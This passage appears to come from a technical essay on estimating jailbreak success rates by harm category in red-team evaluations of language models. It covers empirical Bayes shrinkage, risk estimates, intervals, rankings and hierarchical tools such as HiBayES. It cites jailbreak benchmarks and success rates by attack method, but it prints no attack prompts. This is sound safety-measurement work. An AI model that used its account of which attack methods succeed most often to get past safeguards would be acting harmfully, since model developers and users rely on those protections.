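| 1 | 2 | 1 | 19.7% | 400 | 414 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 32.8% | 1,600 | 1,079 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 32.8% | 400 | 165 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 32.8% | 400 | 737 |
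| 4 | 3 | 1 | 59.2% | 400 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 59.2% | 400 | 1,662 |

The raw rates have a lower average error than the shrunken estimates (260 versus 277), but only because of the category in the last row. Without that category, the shrunken estimates would have clearly lower error.

Swapping the halves reverses the result. If the analyst fits the prior to the second half and tests it on the first, the raw rates again score 260, but the shrunken estimates score 216.

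Such reversals are to be expected even when the prior is correct. Suppose the true prior were the beta prior fitted by moments, and the analyst knew it. With five attempts for fitting and five for testing, shrinkage would reduce squared error by 52 squared points on average, but with twenty categories the standard error of the measured reduction would be about 75. Raw rates would therefore win about one comparison in four by chance. About 170 categories would be needed for the expected reduction to reach twice its standard error.

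Averaging over many splits helps considerably. Neufeld and colleagues recommend splitting the data into several folds and testing on each in turn, because averaging the scores reduces their variance. In the running example, if the prior stays fixed at the full-data fit, the average saving over all possible even splits is 57 squared points, with a standard error of about 27. More splits cannot remove that uncertainty, which comes from having only twenty categories with ten attempts each.

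### Estimating the error without a holdout

An analyst can also estimate the squared error from the full counts. Stein found an unbiased estimate of this error for normal measurements, and Chen and Lei derived a version for binomial counts.

The calculation is simple for an estimate that puts weight w on the raw rate p_i and 1 − w on the overall rate p. Its expected squared error has a noise term, w²θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n, and a bias term, (1 − w)²(θ_i − p)², if one treats the overall rate as fixed. Both contain the unknown true rate, but the counts provide unbiased substitutes:

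- p_i(1 − p_i)/(n − 1) for the noise, θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n
- (p_i − p)² − p_i(1 − p_i)/(n − 1) for the squared distance, (θ_i − p)².

Write A for the average of the first quantity over the categories and D for the average of (p_i − p)². The estimated error is then

w²A + (1 − w)²(D − A),

which is smallest at w = 1 − A/D.

In the running example, A is 101 squared points and D is 603, so the best weight is 83%, close to the 85% from the method of moments. The estimated error falls from 101 to 84 squared points. This reduction of 17 has a standard error of about 10 if we treat the weight as fixed, so the evidence is still weak. However, the result is much more stable than one from a single thinning split, and it applies to estimates from all ten attempts.

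The method needs at least two attempts per category because it divides by n − 1. With one attempt, the expected value of any function of the result is linear in θ, so no function can estimate θ² without bias. Chen and Lei prove that an exact unbiased estimate exists whenever the shrinkage rule is a polynomial of degree less than n in the count. For other rules the estimate can be biased, and a rule with sharp jumps, like the one from the NPMLE, offers less protection against this bias than a smooth one.

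Treating the overall rate as fixed adds a small bias, because every category contributes to that rate. Chen and Lei bound the bias by the largest number of attempts in any category divided by the number of categories, plus a term that approaches zero as the number of categories grows. In the running example, the first term alone is 10/20, or 5,000 squared percentage points, which is far too large to be useful. A direct calculation puts the bias below 2 squared points, about a tenth of the estimated saving.

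Like thinning, the risk estimate is too favourable to raw rates when attempts share prompts, because it then underestimates the noise.

### Three applications with very different weights

Chen and Lei applied their method to three large datasets. Besides the raw rate and the overall rate, their estimator can use a regression prediction g_i for each unit:

θ̂_i = λ₁ p_i + (1 − λ₁) p + λ₂ (g_i − ḡ),

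where ḡ is the average prediction, weighted by sample size. They choose λ₁ and λ₂ to minimize the estimated error. For a difference between two groups, they apply the same formula to each group and subtract.

The first dataset covers the share of students at 423 US colleges who became inventors. The second covers the gap in callback rates between racial groups at 9,821 jobs in a hiring experiment like the one described earlier, but with four applications per group. The third covers the gap in test pass rates between richer and poorer students at 6,398 schools.

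Chen and Lei tested the estimates by holding out about a fifth of the observations for each college and school, and one application per group for each job. The table compares their estimator with the best of three older shrinkage methods, which treat the rates as normally distributed, and with CLOSE, which lets the prior depend on precision.

| | College invention rates | Callback gaps | School test gaps |
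|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the raw rate, λ₁ | 0.98 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Held-out error, binomial estimator | 0.00002867 | 0.1204 | 0.0246 |
| Held-out error, best older shrinkage method | 0.00002894 | 0.1257 | 0.0249 |
| Held-out error, CLOSE with an NPMLE | 0.00003438 | Not applicable | 0.0259 |

The weights differ so much because the ratio of noise to real variation differs. A college's rate reflects all of its students in the data, so the noise is small compared with the real differences between colleges. The overall invention rate is only about 0.6%, but the raw rates are still reliable enough to keep nearly all of the weight. Shrinking toward the overall rate alone would reduce the squared error by at most about 2%.

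With four applications per group and a 25% chance of a callback in both groups, the callback gap for one job would have a standard error of 31 percentage points. The raw gap is therefore very weak evidence about that job, and the best linear estimate gives it no weight. Some employers may still treat the two groups differently. A rule with a single weight cannot pick out a small group of jobs with large gaps, as the 1,000-category example showed for a prior with two groups.

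The binomial estimator had the lowest held-out error in all three cases, 1%, 4% and 1% below the next best method. These percentages understate the difference in accuracy because the scores include noise in the test data, especially for callbacks, where a held-out gap can only be −1, 0 or 1. The comparison leaves out the raw rates, so it doesn't show how much shrinkage reduced error. Chen and Lei also found that the estimated and held-out errors moved almost in parallel across a range of weights, which supports using the risk estimate when there are too few attempts to hold any out.

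For invention rates, CLOSE with an NPMLE had 20% higher error than the binomial estimator, even though it allows a much more flexible prior. CLOSE needs a standard error for each college, and the usual formula is unreliable when successes are rare.

The binomial estimates always average to the overall figure when weighted by sample size. The competing methods' averages can be far from it. In the school data, the overall gap was 26.2 percentage points, but those averages ranged from 22.8 to 60.3.

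### Batting averages and the choice of prior

Baseball allows a stricter test because estimates from early in a season can be checked against later results. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (Brown, 2008) uses first-half results from the 2005 season for all 567 players with more than ten at-bats in that half to predict their second-half averages. It scores the predictions for the 499 players who also had more than ten at-bats in the second half.

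Brown transformed each average so that its noise depended only on the number of at-bats, then subtracted the expected noise in the second half from the squared errors. The table gives the remaining error as a share of the raw averages' error. The last row comes from Feng and Dicker, who analysed the same data with an NPMLE for ability and number of at-bats jointly.

| Prediction | All players | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
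|---|---|---|---|
| Raw first-half average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group mean for everyone | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Normal prior, method of moments | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Normal prior, maximum likelihood | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| James–Stein | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Brown's nonparametric method | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| NPMLE with at-bats | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The raw averages did worst in every column, worse even than predicting the same value for every player. The prior also mattered a great deal when all players were analyzed together. A normal prior removed 41% of the error when Brown fitted it by moments but only 10% when he fitted it by maximum likelihood.

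Brown attributes this gap to two violated assumptions. First, the players form two distinct groups, non-pitchers averaging 25.5% in the first half and pitchers 15.3%, so a normal prior fits badly. Second, better hitters get more at-bats, so maximum likelihood gives them more weight. Because their averages are close together, it underestimates the spread of ability and shrinks almost every player's estimate to the mean. Red teams would create the same problem by making more attempts in categories they expect to be weak. The NPMLE with at-bats probably does best partly because it uses the number of at-bats as evidence about ability.

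Analyzing pitchers and other players separately removes most of the difference between methods. Within each group, the group mean is about as accurate as a fitted prior, and for pitchers it is slightly more accurate than the NPMLE. Knowing which players were pitchers therefore helped more than using a sophisticated prior. In a red-team evaluation, knowing which categories are heavily protected is likely to help more as well.

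The amount of data also changes the result. When Brown used only the first month, the overall mean had a quarter of the raw averages' error, and his nonparametric method had 17%. With five months of data on non-pitchers, the mean had 96% of the raw averages' error, and the James–Stein estimator had 81%. He calculates that a non-pitcher would need about one and a half seasons of at-bats before his own average predicted better than the group mean.

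Small differences in the table are not very reliable. In Brown's simulations, the gaps between the shrinkage methods for non-pitchers had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.20, even with 486 players for fitting. He doubts that the methods would rank the same way in other seasons, and treats as firmly established only that the raw averages perform worse.

Shrinkage also helps more in baseball than it would in many red-team evaluations. In Brown's simulation for non-pitchers, ability has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points in batting average, compared with 23 points for the true rates in the running example. Raw rates contain far more information about categories when their true rates differ that much.

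### Accuracy on language-model benchmarks

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, appear to have made the first extensive test of empirical Bayes on subgroups of language-model benchmarks. They estimated the accuracy of four small open models on topics within larger sets of questions. Their estimator shrinks each topic's raw rate toward a regression prediction instead of the overall rate:

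estimate = [A / (A + σ_g²)] · Z_g + [σ_g² / (A + σ_g²)] · f(X_g).

Here Z_g is the raw accuracy on topic g, σ_g² is its estimated sampling variance, and f(X_g) is the prediction from the topic's features. A measures how much true accuracy varies around the predictions:

A = average of [ (Z_g − f(X_g))² − σ_g² ], or zero if this is negative.

With a constant prediction, this reduces to ordinary shrinkage toward the mean. Good predictions make A smaller, so the estimate relies on them more.

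Fogliato and colleagues made the predictions with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They gave it numerical representations of the questions' text, the models' confidence in their answers, and labels for the model and task. To avoid judging the predictions on the data that produced them, they split the sample in two, fitted the regression on one half and applied it to the other, then swapped the halves.

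The main tests used twelve multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and Toxigen (hate speech). Others covered commonsense reasoning, medicine and mathematics. The experiments used from 40 to more than 200 subgroups. The researchers drew a small sample from each dataset, calculated the estimates, and scored them against accuracy on the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000 times.

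On average, the combined estimates had 30% lower squared error than the raw rates and 20% lower error than the regression alone. A separate experiment gave every subgroup the same number of questions. The table shows the median result across datasets, as a share of the raw rates' error.

| Questions per subgroup | Regression alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
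| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

With ten questions per subgroup, the 19% improvement is similar to the 15% expected in the running example. As samples grow, the regression becomes worse than the raw rates because its bias does not shrink. The combined estimate avoids this by giving the raw rates more weight.

These results are strong evidence that shrinkage works on real language-model data, though it did not always give the lowest error. On the BIG-bench tasks that required the model to generate text, the raw rates were already very accurate, and the combined estimate had a 60% higher squared error. In experiments on data tables, the regression alone beat the combined estimate on two datasets with fewer than ten subgroups. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that having so few groups makes both f and A hard to estimate.

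The 95% intervals for the combined estimates were about 20% narrower than those for the raw rates, and in most cases they contained the full-dataset accuracy at least 90% of the time. This coverage is an average over the subgroups, so it could be much lower for some of them.

Most of the regression's useful information came from the model labels and confidence scores. Removing the text representations or the task features made little difference. The predictions for one model therefore varied little from task to task, which means much of the benefit came from something close to shrinkage toward that model's average. An evaluator without good predictors would probably still get part of that benefit.

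For jailbreaks, the method would need to calculate the sampling variance from the predicted rate. Its current variance estimate is zero when every attempt fails, so the eight categories with no successes in the running example would keep estimates of exactly 0%.

### Predictions from automated judges

*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) combines shrinkage with machine predictions for many groups that each have a few reliable labels and many predictions. In a red-team evaluation, people could label a few responses per category while an automated judge scored every response.

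Their method first corrects the machine predictions within each group:

corrected rate = Ȳ + λ · (Z̃ − Z̄).

Ȳ is the average human label, Z̄ is the judge's average prediction for the same responses, and Z̃ is its average prediction for the unlabelled ones. Suppose people label two of ten responses as successes, while the judge classifies three of those ten and 25% of the rest as successes. With λ = 1, the corrected rate is 20% + (25% − 30%) = 15%. This correction removes the judge's average bias in each category, even when the bias differs between categories.

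The method then shrinks each corrected rate toward the average prediction for that group and sets the amount of shrinkage using an unbiased risk estimate similar to Chen and Lei's. Li and Ignatiadis report better accuracy than standard methods on simulated and real data. The gain depends on how well the predictions track the real labels, so a weak judge would help much less.

Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, warn against judging a method by its average error alone. They simulated school test scores for small groups of students in different US states. A model that pools strongly across states had an average absolute error of 5.2 points when the states were similar and 7.5 when they were not. A model that adapts its pooling to the data had errors of nearly 11 points in both cases. But the strongly pooled model's 95% intervals contained the true mean only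 72% of the time when the states were similar and 50% when they were not, compared with 93% for the adaptive model.

### The missing test on jailbreaks

No published study appears to have checked empirical Bayes estimates of jailbreak rates by category against much larger samples. In the closest work, SABER predicts a single best-of-N rate for a whole set of queries, and Llewellyn and colleagues reduce errors on held-out attack prompts but use a fixed prior. Ford and colleagues fitted a Bayesian mixed-effects model to attack results, with harm category and technique among the predictors, but they used it to explain differences in success rather than to forecast results in larger samples.

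Existing data suggest that the benefit of shrinkage would depend heavily on how evaluators define the categories. Maple and colleagues report that success rates under attack, averaged over eight models, ranged only from 14.8% to 22.7% across hazards. Rates in that range have a standard deviation of at most 4 percentage points. With ten attempts per hazard, the best estimate would give the raw rate a weight below 10%, and shrinkage would remove most of the error. Success rates for individual models may vary more across hazards than these averages do.

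Success rates differ much more between categories based on attack method. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 responses covering 100 harmful goals, 12 jailbreak methods and 11 target-model configurations. People reviewed the labels in two rounds. Success rates range from 5% for unmodified requests to 48% for one of the methods. The standard deviation across ten of the reported rates is about 15 points, which implies a weight of roughly 60% on the raw rate when each category has ten attempts.

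HAJailBench could provide a first test of whether shrunken estimates beat raw rates. Its 132 combinations of method and target have about 84 responses each, so an analyst could draw ten from every combination, fit a prior, and score both the shrunken estimates and the raw rates against the remaining responses. The same harmful goals recur across combinations, so the analyst should draw goals separately for each combination. Averaging the results over many repeated draws would reduce sampling noise. The test would not show whether the same prior works for types of harm.

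A decisive experiment would test several models on about twenty harm categories, with 500 new prompts in each. That is 10,000 attempts per model, as many as Feng and colleagues made on a single query in each SABER set-up. The evaluators could randomly divide each category's attempts into fifty sets of ten, treat each set as a small evaluation, and score its estimates against the other 490 attempts. They should choose all the settings in advance and compare raw rates, the overall rate, linear shrinkage, a beta prior, the NPMLE and shrinkage toward a regression prediction. Repeating the analysis with three and thirty attempts per category would show where shrinkage stops being worthwhile.

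The larger sample would still contain the judge's errors, so people should label a random sample of responses from every category. Evaluators can then also score the estimates against the rate of real successes. They should report the error separately for the most vulnerable categories, where shrinkage can do harm.

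## Intervals, rankings and the worst categories

Shrinkage can lower the average error across categories and still give a badly misleading estimate for one of them. This risk is greatest for the category with the highest success rate, which usually matters most. An evaluator also can't judge from posterior means alone how uncertain each rate is, how many categories are dangerous, or which to fix first.

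### The category at the top of the table

In the running example, if the beta prior is fitted by moments, the shrunken estimate for a category with a true rate of 90% would average 79% over many repetitions of the evaluation. That is 11 points too low and makes the model look safer than it is.

The raw rate tends to overstate the true rate when evaluators choose a category because its raw rate is the highest. If the true rates came from the fitted beta prior, the highest of the twenty raw rates would average 80%, while that category's true rate would average 70%.

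Both biases are real, and which one matters depends on why evaluators singled out the category. If they noticed it because of its high score, they need the posterior mean, which requires no further adjustment for that selection as long as the prior is correct. If they had reason to expect a weakness before the test, the category is not exchangeable with the others, so there is no justification for shrinking its estimate toward their average.

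### Limiting how far an estimate can move

In the early 1970s, Efron and Morris proposed a compromise called limited translation, the safeguard applied earlier to the baseball averages. It limits how far a shrunken estimate can move from the raw rate to D standard errors. If all ten attempts in a category fail, its own estimated standard error is zero, which would prevent any shrinkage. For success rates it is therefore safer to use the average standard error, which is 9.9 points in the running example.

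With D set to one half, no estimate moves more than 4.9 points, and the estimate for nine successes in ten attempts is 85% instead of 79%. For a category with a true rate of 90%, the typical error is 10.7 points with this cap, 13.6 without it and 9.5 for the raw rate. Averaged over the fitted prior, the cap loses about 14% of the reduction in squared error from shrinkage. It also limits the harm to an extreme category, where the capped estimate is the raw rate shifted by a constant. Its expected squared error there exceeds the raw rate's by the square of that constant.

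The cap matters more when categories are small. With three attempts per category, the same prior pulls an observed success rate of 100% down to 69%. A cap of one standard error, here 18 points, stops the estimate from falling below 82%. The analyst should choose D, which sets the cap, before seeing the results, because it affects how alarming the highest estimates look.

### Counting and ranking dangerous categories

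Posterior means are less spread out than the true rates they estimate. The variance of the true rates equals the variance of the posterior means plus the average variance that remains within each posterior. Under the beta model,

variance of posterior means = V · n / (n + α + β),

while the raw rates have variance V · (n + α + β) / n. In the running example, the standard deviations are 21 points for posterior means, 23 for true rates and 25 for raw rates. With three attempts per category they would be 18, 23 and 29.

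Counting the estimates above a threshold can therefore give the wrong number of dangerous categories. The table assumes 1,000 categories with three attempts each and true rates drawn from the fitted beta prior.

| Method | Categories above 50% |
|---|---|
| True rates | 124 |
| Counting raw rates | 156 |
| Counting posterior means | 54 |
| Counting estimates stretched to the right spread | 156 |
| Adding up posterior probabilities | 124 |

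The posterior means miss more than half of the dangerous categories, largely because a category with two successes in three attempts gets an estimate of 49%, just below the 50% threshold. The last row adds up each category's posterior probability of having a true rate above 50%. If the prior is correct, this sum matches, on average, the number of categories whose true rate is above the threshold, and the same holds for any other threshold.

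The stretched estimates put a weight of √w on the raw rate, where w is the usual weight n / (n + α + β). This makes their variance equal that of the true rates, which suits a chart meant to show how much categories differ. In the running example, the weight rises from 85% to 92%, and a category with nine successes in ten attempts gets an estimate of 84%. About a quarter of the reduction in squared error is lost. The table shows that counts can still be wrong at some thresholds even when the variance is correct.

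Rankings call for another calculation. A category's expected rank, counting from the most vulnerable, is

1 + Σ_j P(θ_j > θ_i | data),

where the sum covers all the other categories. In the running example, the categories with nine, seven and five successes have expected ranks of about 1.2, 2.1 and 3.5. The category with nine has roughly an 80% chance of being the most vulnerable of the twenty. The two categories with three successes share rank 4.5 by raw rate but have an expected rank of about 6, because many categories with lower scores could really be worse.

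A plain ranking is even less reliable when categories have different numbers of attempts. As shown earlier, shrinkage moves a category with two successes in two attempts below one with nine in ten, but there is still about a one-in-four chance that the category with two attempts is more vulnerable.

### A decision with unequal costs

Developers often set a threshold and act when a measured rate crosses it. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, object that a single number gives no guidance near the threshold, since few people would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky if the threshold were 25%. They recommend criteria that use probabilities.

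Suppose that developers want to fix every category with a true rate above 30%. Let p be the posterior probability that a category is above it. Leaving the category alone has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and fixing it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. Fixing is cheaper when

p > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, developers should act on any category with a probability above 10%. The table lists these probabilities for the running example under the beta prior fitted by moments and under the NPMLE.

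| Successes out of 10 | Categories | Beta prior | NPMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 18% | 1% |
| 3 | 2 | 41% | 7% |
| 5 | 1 | 85% | 82% |
| 7 | 1 | 99% | over 99% |
| 9 | 1 | over 99% | over 99% |

Under the beta prior, the probability rule implies that developers should fix the eight categories with two or more successes. Fixing only the categories whose posterior mean exceeds 30% would cover three of those eight. If one false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the expected total loss is 5.5 units for the probability rule and 14.0 for the posterior-mean rule.

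Under the NPMLE, the probability rule selects only three categories. The data barely favour either prior, so the choice of prior determines whether the rule selects the five categories with two or three successes. Running ten more attempts in each of these five would add 50 attempts, a quarter of the number in the original evaluation, and would give developers more information than further argument about the prior.

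### Why a fitted prior gives intervals that are too narrow

A posterior distribution also gives an interval. Under the beta prior fitted by maximum likelihood, a category with no successes in ten attempts has a 95% posterior interval from 0% to 18%. The exact interval reaches 31%, so the prior appears to nearly halve the uncertainty.

This calculation treats α and β as known. At the two ends of the 95% range for α described earlier, the upper limit would be 13% or 24%. In general,

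total variance = average posterior variance + variance of the posterior mean across plausible priors,

and an interval calculated from one fitted prior leaves out the last term.

Morris suggested a simple correction for the normal model. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) gives the version for shrinkage toward a fixed value, which adds 2d² / (K − 2) to the variance, where d is the distance that shrinkage moved the estimate. For nine successes in ten, d is 10.9 points, and the posterior standard deviation rises from 11.4 to 11.9 points. For a category with no successes, d is under 3 points and the interval hardly changes, although its upper limit depends heavily on the prior. The formula assumes symmetric, bell-shaped uncertainty, which describes a rate near zero poorly.

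Laird and Louis proposed a bootstrap correction in 1987 that avoids this assumption. For the running example it would work as follows:

1. Draw twenty true rates from the fitted beta prior and simulate ten attempts for each.
2. Fit a new α and β to the simulated counts.
3. Calculate the posterior for the category's actual count under the new prior.
4. Repeat this many times, average the posteriors and take an interval from the average.

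The interval widens because the refitted priors vary. But they are all beta distributions, so the bootstrap doesn't account for the possibility that the true prior has a different shape. Armstrong and colleagues know of no formal result that justifies either Morris's correction or a bootstrap adjustment that Carlin and Louis proposed in 2000.

### Average coverage and coverage for each category

Even a perfectly calibrated posterior interval gives a weaker guarantee than many readers assume. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (Hoff, 2022) distinguishes between two kinds of coverage. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contain the true value 95% of the time for every group, whereas empirical Bayes intervals aim to do so on average across groups, and their coverage can approach zero for a group far from the others.

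Hoff illustrates this with normal data in which the noise and the real variation are equal. A 95% posterior interval contains the true value 99% of the time when that value is at the centre of the prior, 78% of the time when it is two prior standard deviations away, and 41% of the time when it is three away. Hoff adds that the outlying groups are often the ones that cause most concern.

The problem is smaller in the running example because its prior is weak. For a category with a true rate of 90%, the posterior interval contains that rate 93% of the time with ten attempts. With three attempts, the interval contains it only if all three succeed, which happens 73% of the time.

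The same thing can happen with intervals designed to be robust. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) includes simulated trials in which robust intervals for subgroup effects had the stated coverage on average, but in some of the finer divisions into subgroups, coverage for the worst subgroup was far below that level. The paper describes this as a tradeoff for shorter intervals.

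Intervals can borrow information from other groups and still have 95% coverage for each group. In 1963 Pratt found the interval that has exactly 95% coverage for every true value and is as short as possible on average under a given prior. Yu and Hoff extended the idea to many groups in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (2016), using the other groups' data to estimate the prior. If that prior is wrong, the intervals become longer, but their coverage stays at 95%.

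Hoff demonstrates the method on radon measurements from 916 homes in 82 Minnesota counties. The new intervals were narrower than the standard ones in 77 counties, and the standard intervals were 30% wider on average. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Pratt's results imply that when the noise is normal with known variance, 95% intervals with guaranteed coverage for each unit can be at most 15% shorter than the standard ones. The radon intervals probably shrank by more than this because many counties had few homes and unknown variances. A version for jailbreak counts would have to replace the normal tests with exact binomial ones.

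### Intervals that allow for the wrong prior

Armstrong and colleagues aim for average coverage without assuming that the true values follow a normal distribution. They keep the usual shrunken estimate but widen the interval around it. Under a normal prior, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 · √w · σ, where w is the weight on the raw measurement and σ is its standard error. If the prior has another shape with the same variance, this interval's average coverage can fall to 74%.

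That worst case occurs when shrinkage is almost complete. The interval is then the overall average plus or minus about 1.96 prior standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, allows up to 1/1.96², or 26%, of the true values to lie outside it. The shortfall in coverage is smaller when the measurements get more weight, and as a rule of thumb it is less than five percentage points if w is at least 0.3.

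The repair starts from b, the bias that shrinkage introduces, measured in standard errors of the shrunken estimate. An interval that extends χ of these standard errors to either side misses the true value with probability P(|Z − b| ≥ χ), where Z is a standard normal variable. The analyst doesn't know b for any single unit, but can use the data to estimate the average of b² across units and, less precisely, the average of b⁴. A linear program finds the distribution of b with those averages that gives the highest miss rate. The analyst then increases χ until the miss rate under that distribution falls to 5%.

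When the normal prior is correct and w is at least 0.1, the robust intervals are at most 11.4% longer than the ordinary ones. The researchers also simulated 24 combinations of prior and noise level with 100 to 500 units. With ten normally distributed observations per unit, the lowest average coverage was 91.8% for the robust intervals and 79.2% for the ordinary ones. With strongly skewed observations, which are more like attempts that rarely succeed, these minimums were 87.8% and 77.8%.

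In a study of how 595 US commuting zones affect children's later incomes, the average weight on the raw measurement was 9% for poorer families and 3% for richer ones. The robust 90% intervals were 75% to 88% shorter than intervals without shrinkage. Ordinary posterior intervals could have missed 23% to 28% of the true effects instead of the intended 10%.

By this rule of thumb, the running example's weight of 85% is safe. With ten attempts per hazard, the average hazard rates in Maple and colleagues' benchmark would be riskier, because the weight would be below 10%. The standard method needs a known standard error for each category, which small binomial counts do not provide. Armstrong and colleagues describe a general procedure and apply it to Poisson counts. For a binomial version, an analyst could calculate the exact miss rate at each true rate by summing over the n + 1 possible counts.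 Estimating the fourth moment would require at least four attempts per category. The guarantees also assume many units, and even the smallest simulations had five times as many as the running example.

Intervals that achieve their stated coverage on average across all categories may not achieve it for the categories with the highest scores. Armstrong and colleagues provide a version for categories whose measurements fall in a chosen range, which recalculates the margin for that group alone. *Optimal post-selection inference for sparse signals* (2018) goes further, with intervals that adjust for selection, keep exact coverage for every true value and are as short as possible on average. This guarantee suits a headline about a model's weakest category.

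### Uncertainty about the posterior mean

Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis*, study how accurately the data determine the posterior mean itself. Their main example is an insurer that wants to charge one premium to everyone who made the same number of claims. The insurer needs the average risk in that group, so an interval for the posterior mean is the right one. A red team that planned one policy for all categories with no successes would need the same kind of interval. This interval does not measure how much the categories in the group differ, so reporting it in a table as the interval for one category's rate would be a mistake.

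In one of their methods, F-localization, the analyst first finds all distributions of counts compatible with the observed frequencies at the 95% level. A computer then searches all the priors that predict one of those distributions for the lowest and highest posterior means. The method remains valid when the data do not identify the prior, because the search includes every prior that fits. It also covers all questions about the prior at once. Their alternative, AMARI, targets one question at a time and usually gives shorter intervals.

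The Swiss insurance data covered 119,853 policyholders. For those with no claims, both methods put the average risk between 0.13 and 0.14 claims a year. Only 45 made four claims, and their interval was 0.52 to 1.64 with F-localization and 0.58 to 1.39 with AMARI.

Twenty categories are far too few for the simplest version of F-localization. It allows the cumulative distribution of counts to differ from the observed one by up to

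√( log(2/0.05) / (2K) ),

which is 30 percentage points for K = 20 and 4 points for K = 1,000. In the running example, a prior that gives every category a true rate of 18.5% stays within this margin. The interval for a category with nine successes in ten must therefore extend down to 18.5% or lower. A sharper version for discrete counts goes back to Lord and Cressie in 1975, but it needs a reasonable expected number of categories at every count.

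Gu and colleagues apply these methods to paired binomial counts from the Mexico City hiring experiment, where the data do not identify the prior. They consider the probability that an employer discriminates, and also the odds that more women than men would get a callback if each employer received four more applications from women and four from men. A further experiment could settle the second question. For employers that had called back four women and no men, the three lower 95% limits on these odds were between 8.5 and 17 to one. For those that had called back one woman and no men, all three were below even odds, so the data did not show a preference.

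Asking about future attempts also works well for jailbreaks. After ten failures in the running example, the probability that at least one of the next ten attempts succeeds is 24% under both the beta prior fitted by maximum likelihood and the NPMLE. The two priors differ sharply on whether a rate exceeds 15% and whether it could be exactly zero, but those differences nearly cancel in this forecast. They would matter in a forecast of the next thousand attempts.

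Gu and colleagues also warn against relying on averages for serious decisions about individual employers. If 99% of the employers with a given pattern discriminate, auditing all of them wastes only 1% of the effort. For sanctions, they instead suggest methods that control the error for each employer without assuming that employers are exchangeable. A red team faces a similar choice between scheduling more tests and declaring a particular category safe.

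### Full Bayes and HiBayES

Another way to account for uncertainty about α and β is to give them a prior of their own. A full Bayesian analysis calculates

p(θ_i | all data) = ∫ p(θ_i | x_i, α, β) · p(α, β | all data) dα dβ.

The method weights each plausible pair of prior parameters by its posterior probability, so the intervals widen without a separate correction. It also avoids the collapse that occurs when the estimated variance is zero or every attempt fails, because it doesn't rely on a single fitted prior.

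Luettgau and colleagues, who work at AISI, built HiBayES for this kind of analysis. It is a software package for hierarchical models of AI evaluations, in which attempts belong to tasks, tasks to subdomains and subdomains to domains. The simplest model in the paper is

x_j ~ Bin(n_j, p_j), log( p_j / (1 − p_j) ) ~ N(μ, σ²),

with further priors on μ and σ. The program draws thousands of samples from the joint posterior and reports the average and a 95% interval for each level.

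The researchers demonstrate HiBayES on public capability benchmarks, not on jailbreaks. They estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% (interval 44% to 49%) on 1,257 coding items and 84% (83% to 85%) on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all items would be about 78%, because most of them are reasoning items. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains. When the researchers compared Claude with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, HiBayES gave differences similar to those from conventional t-tests.

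The HiBayES intervals cover 95% and the conventional error bars show only one standard error, so it is unfair of Luettgau and colleagues to present the wider HiBayES intervals as a sign that conventional bars are overconfident. Extending the conventional bars to 1.96 standard errors gives 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost the same as HiBayES. With more than a thousand items per domain, pooling can improve the estimates only a little.

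The third demonstration is closer to a red-team evaluation. Four language models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, usually ten times per task and setting. Most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%. A beta-binomial model predicted the data better than a plain binomial model, as measured by an information criterion that estimates accuracy on new data. Jailbreak queries also often have success rates near 0% or 100%, which supports using a beta-binomial model for them too.

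In its own summary of *HiBayES*, UK AISI argues that the framework could reduce the amount of data an evaluation needs. That is plausible, but none of the demonstrations compares estimates from small samples with results from much larger ones. In the coding and reasoning model, the prior on σ makes values above 0.2 unlikely. At an average success rate of 20%, a σ of 0.2 corresponds to a spread of about 3 percentage points, compared with 23 points in the running example. Thousands of items can outweigh such a prior, but ten attempts per category may not.

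The paper's test for equivalence is also risky with small samples. It treats two systems as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The exact interval for two successes in ten, 3% to 56%, contains the interval for 400 successes in 1,000, so the two rates would count as equivalent even though a sample of ten is too small to show that they are.

A fully Bayesian analysis does not solve several problems with red-team data. If ten attempts cannot distinguish two priors, the posterior keeps the relative weights the analyst first gave them. Shared prompts, biased judges and protected categories distort the results unless the analyst models them. The interval for an outlying category still has worse coverage than average.

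### Sets of priors

An analyst who cannot defend one prior can calculate the results under many and report the range. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called HIP-LLM. Like HiBayES, HIP-LLM groups tasks into domains and subdomains, and results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain. The assessor specifies a set of priors, and the program reports an envelope that contains the posterior distributions from every prior in the set.

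HIP-LLM measures reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. For one category and N independent attempts, this probability would be the average of (1 − θ)^N over the posterior, or 1 minus the best-of-N rate. HIP-LLM weights the domains by an *operational profile*, meaning how often users make each type of request. It criticizes HiBayES for lacking such a profile and using priors that contain little outside knowledge.

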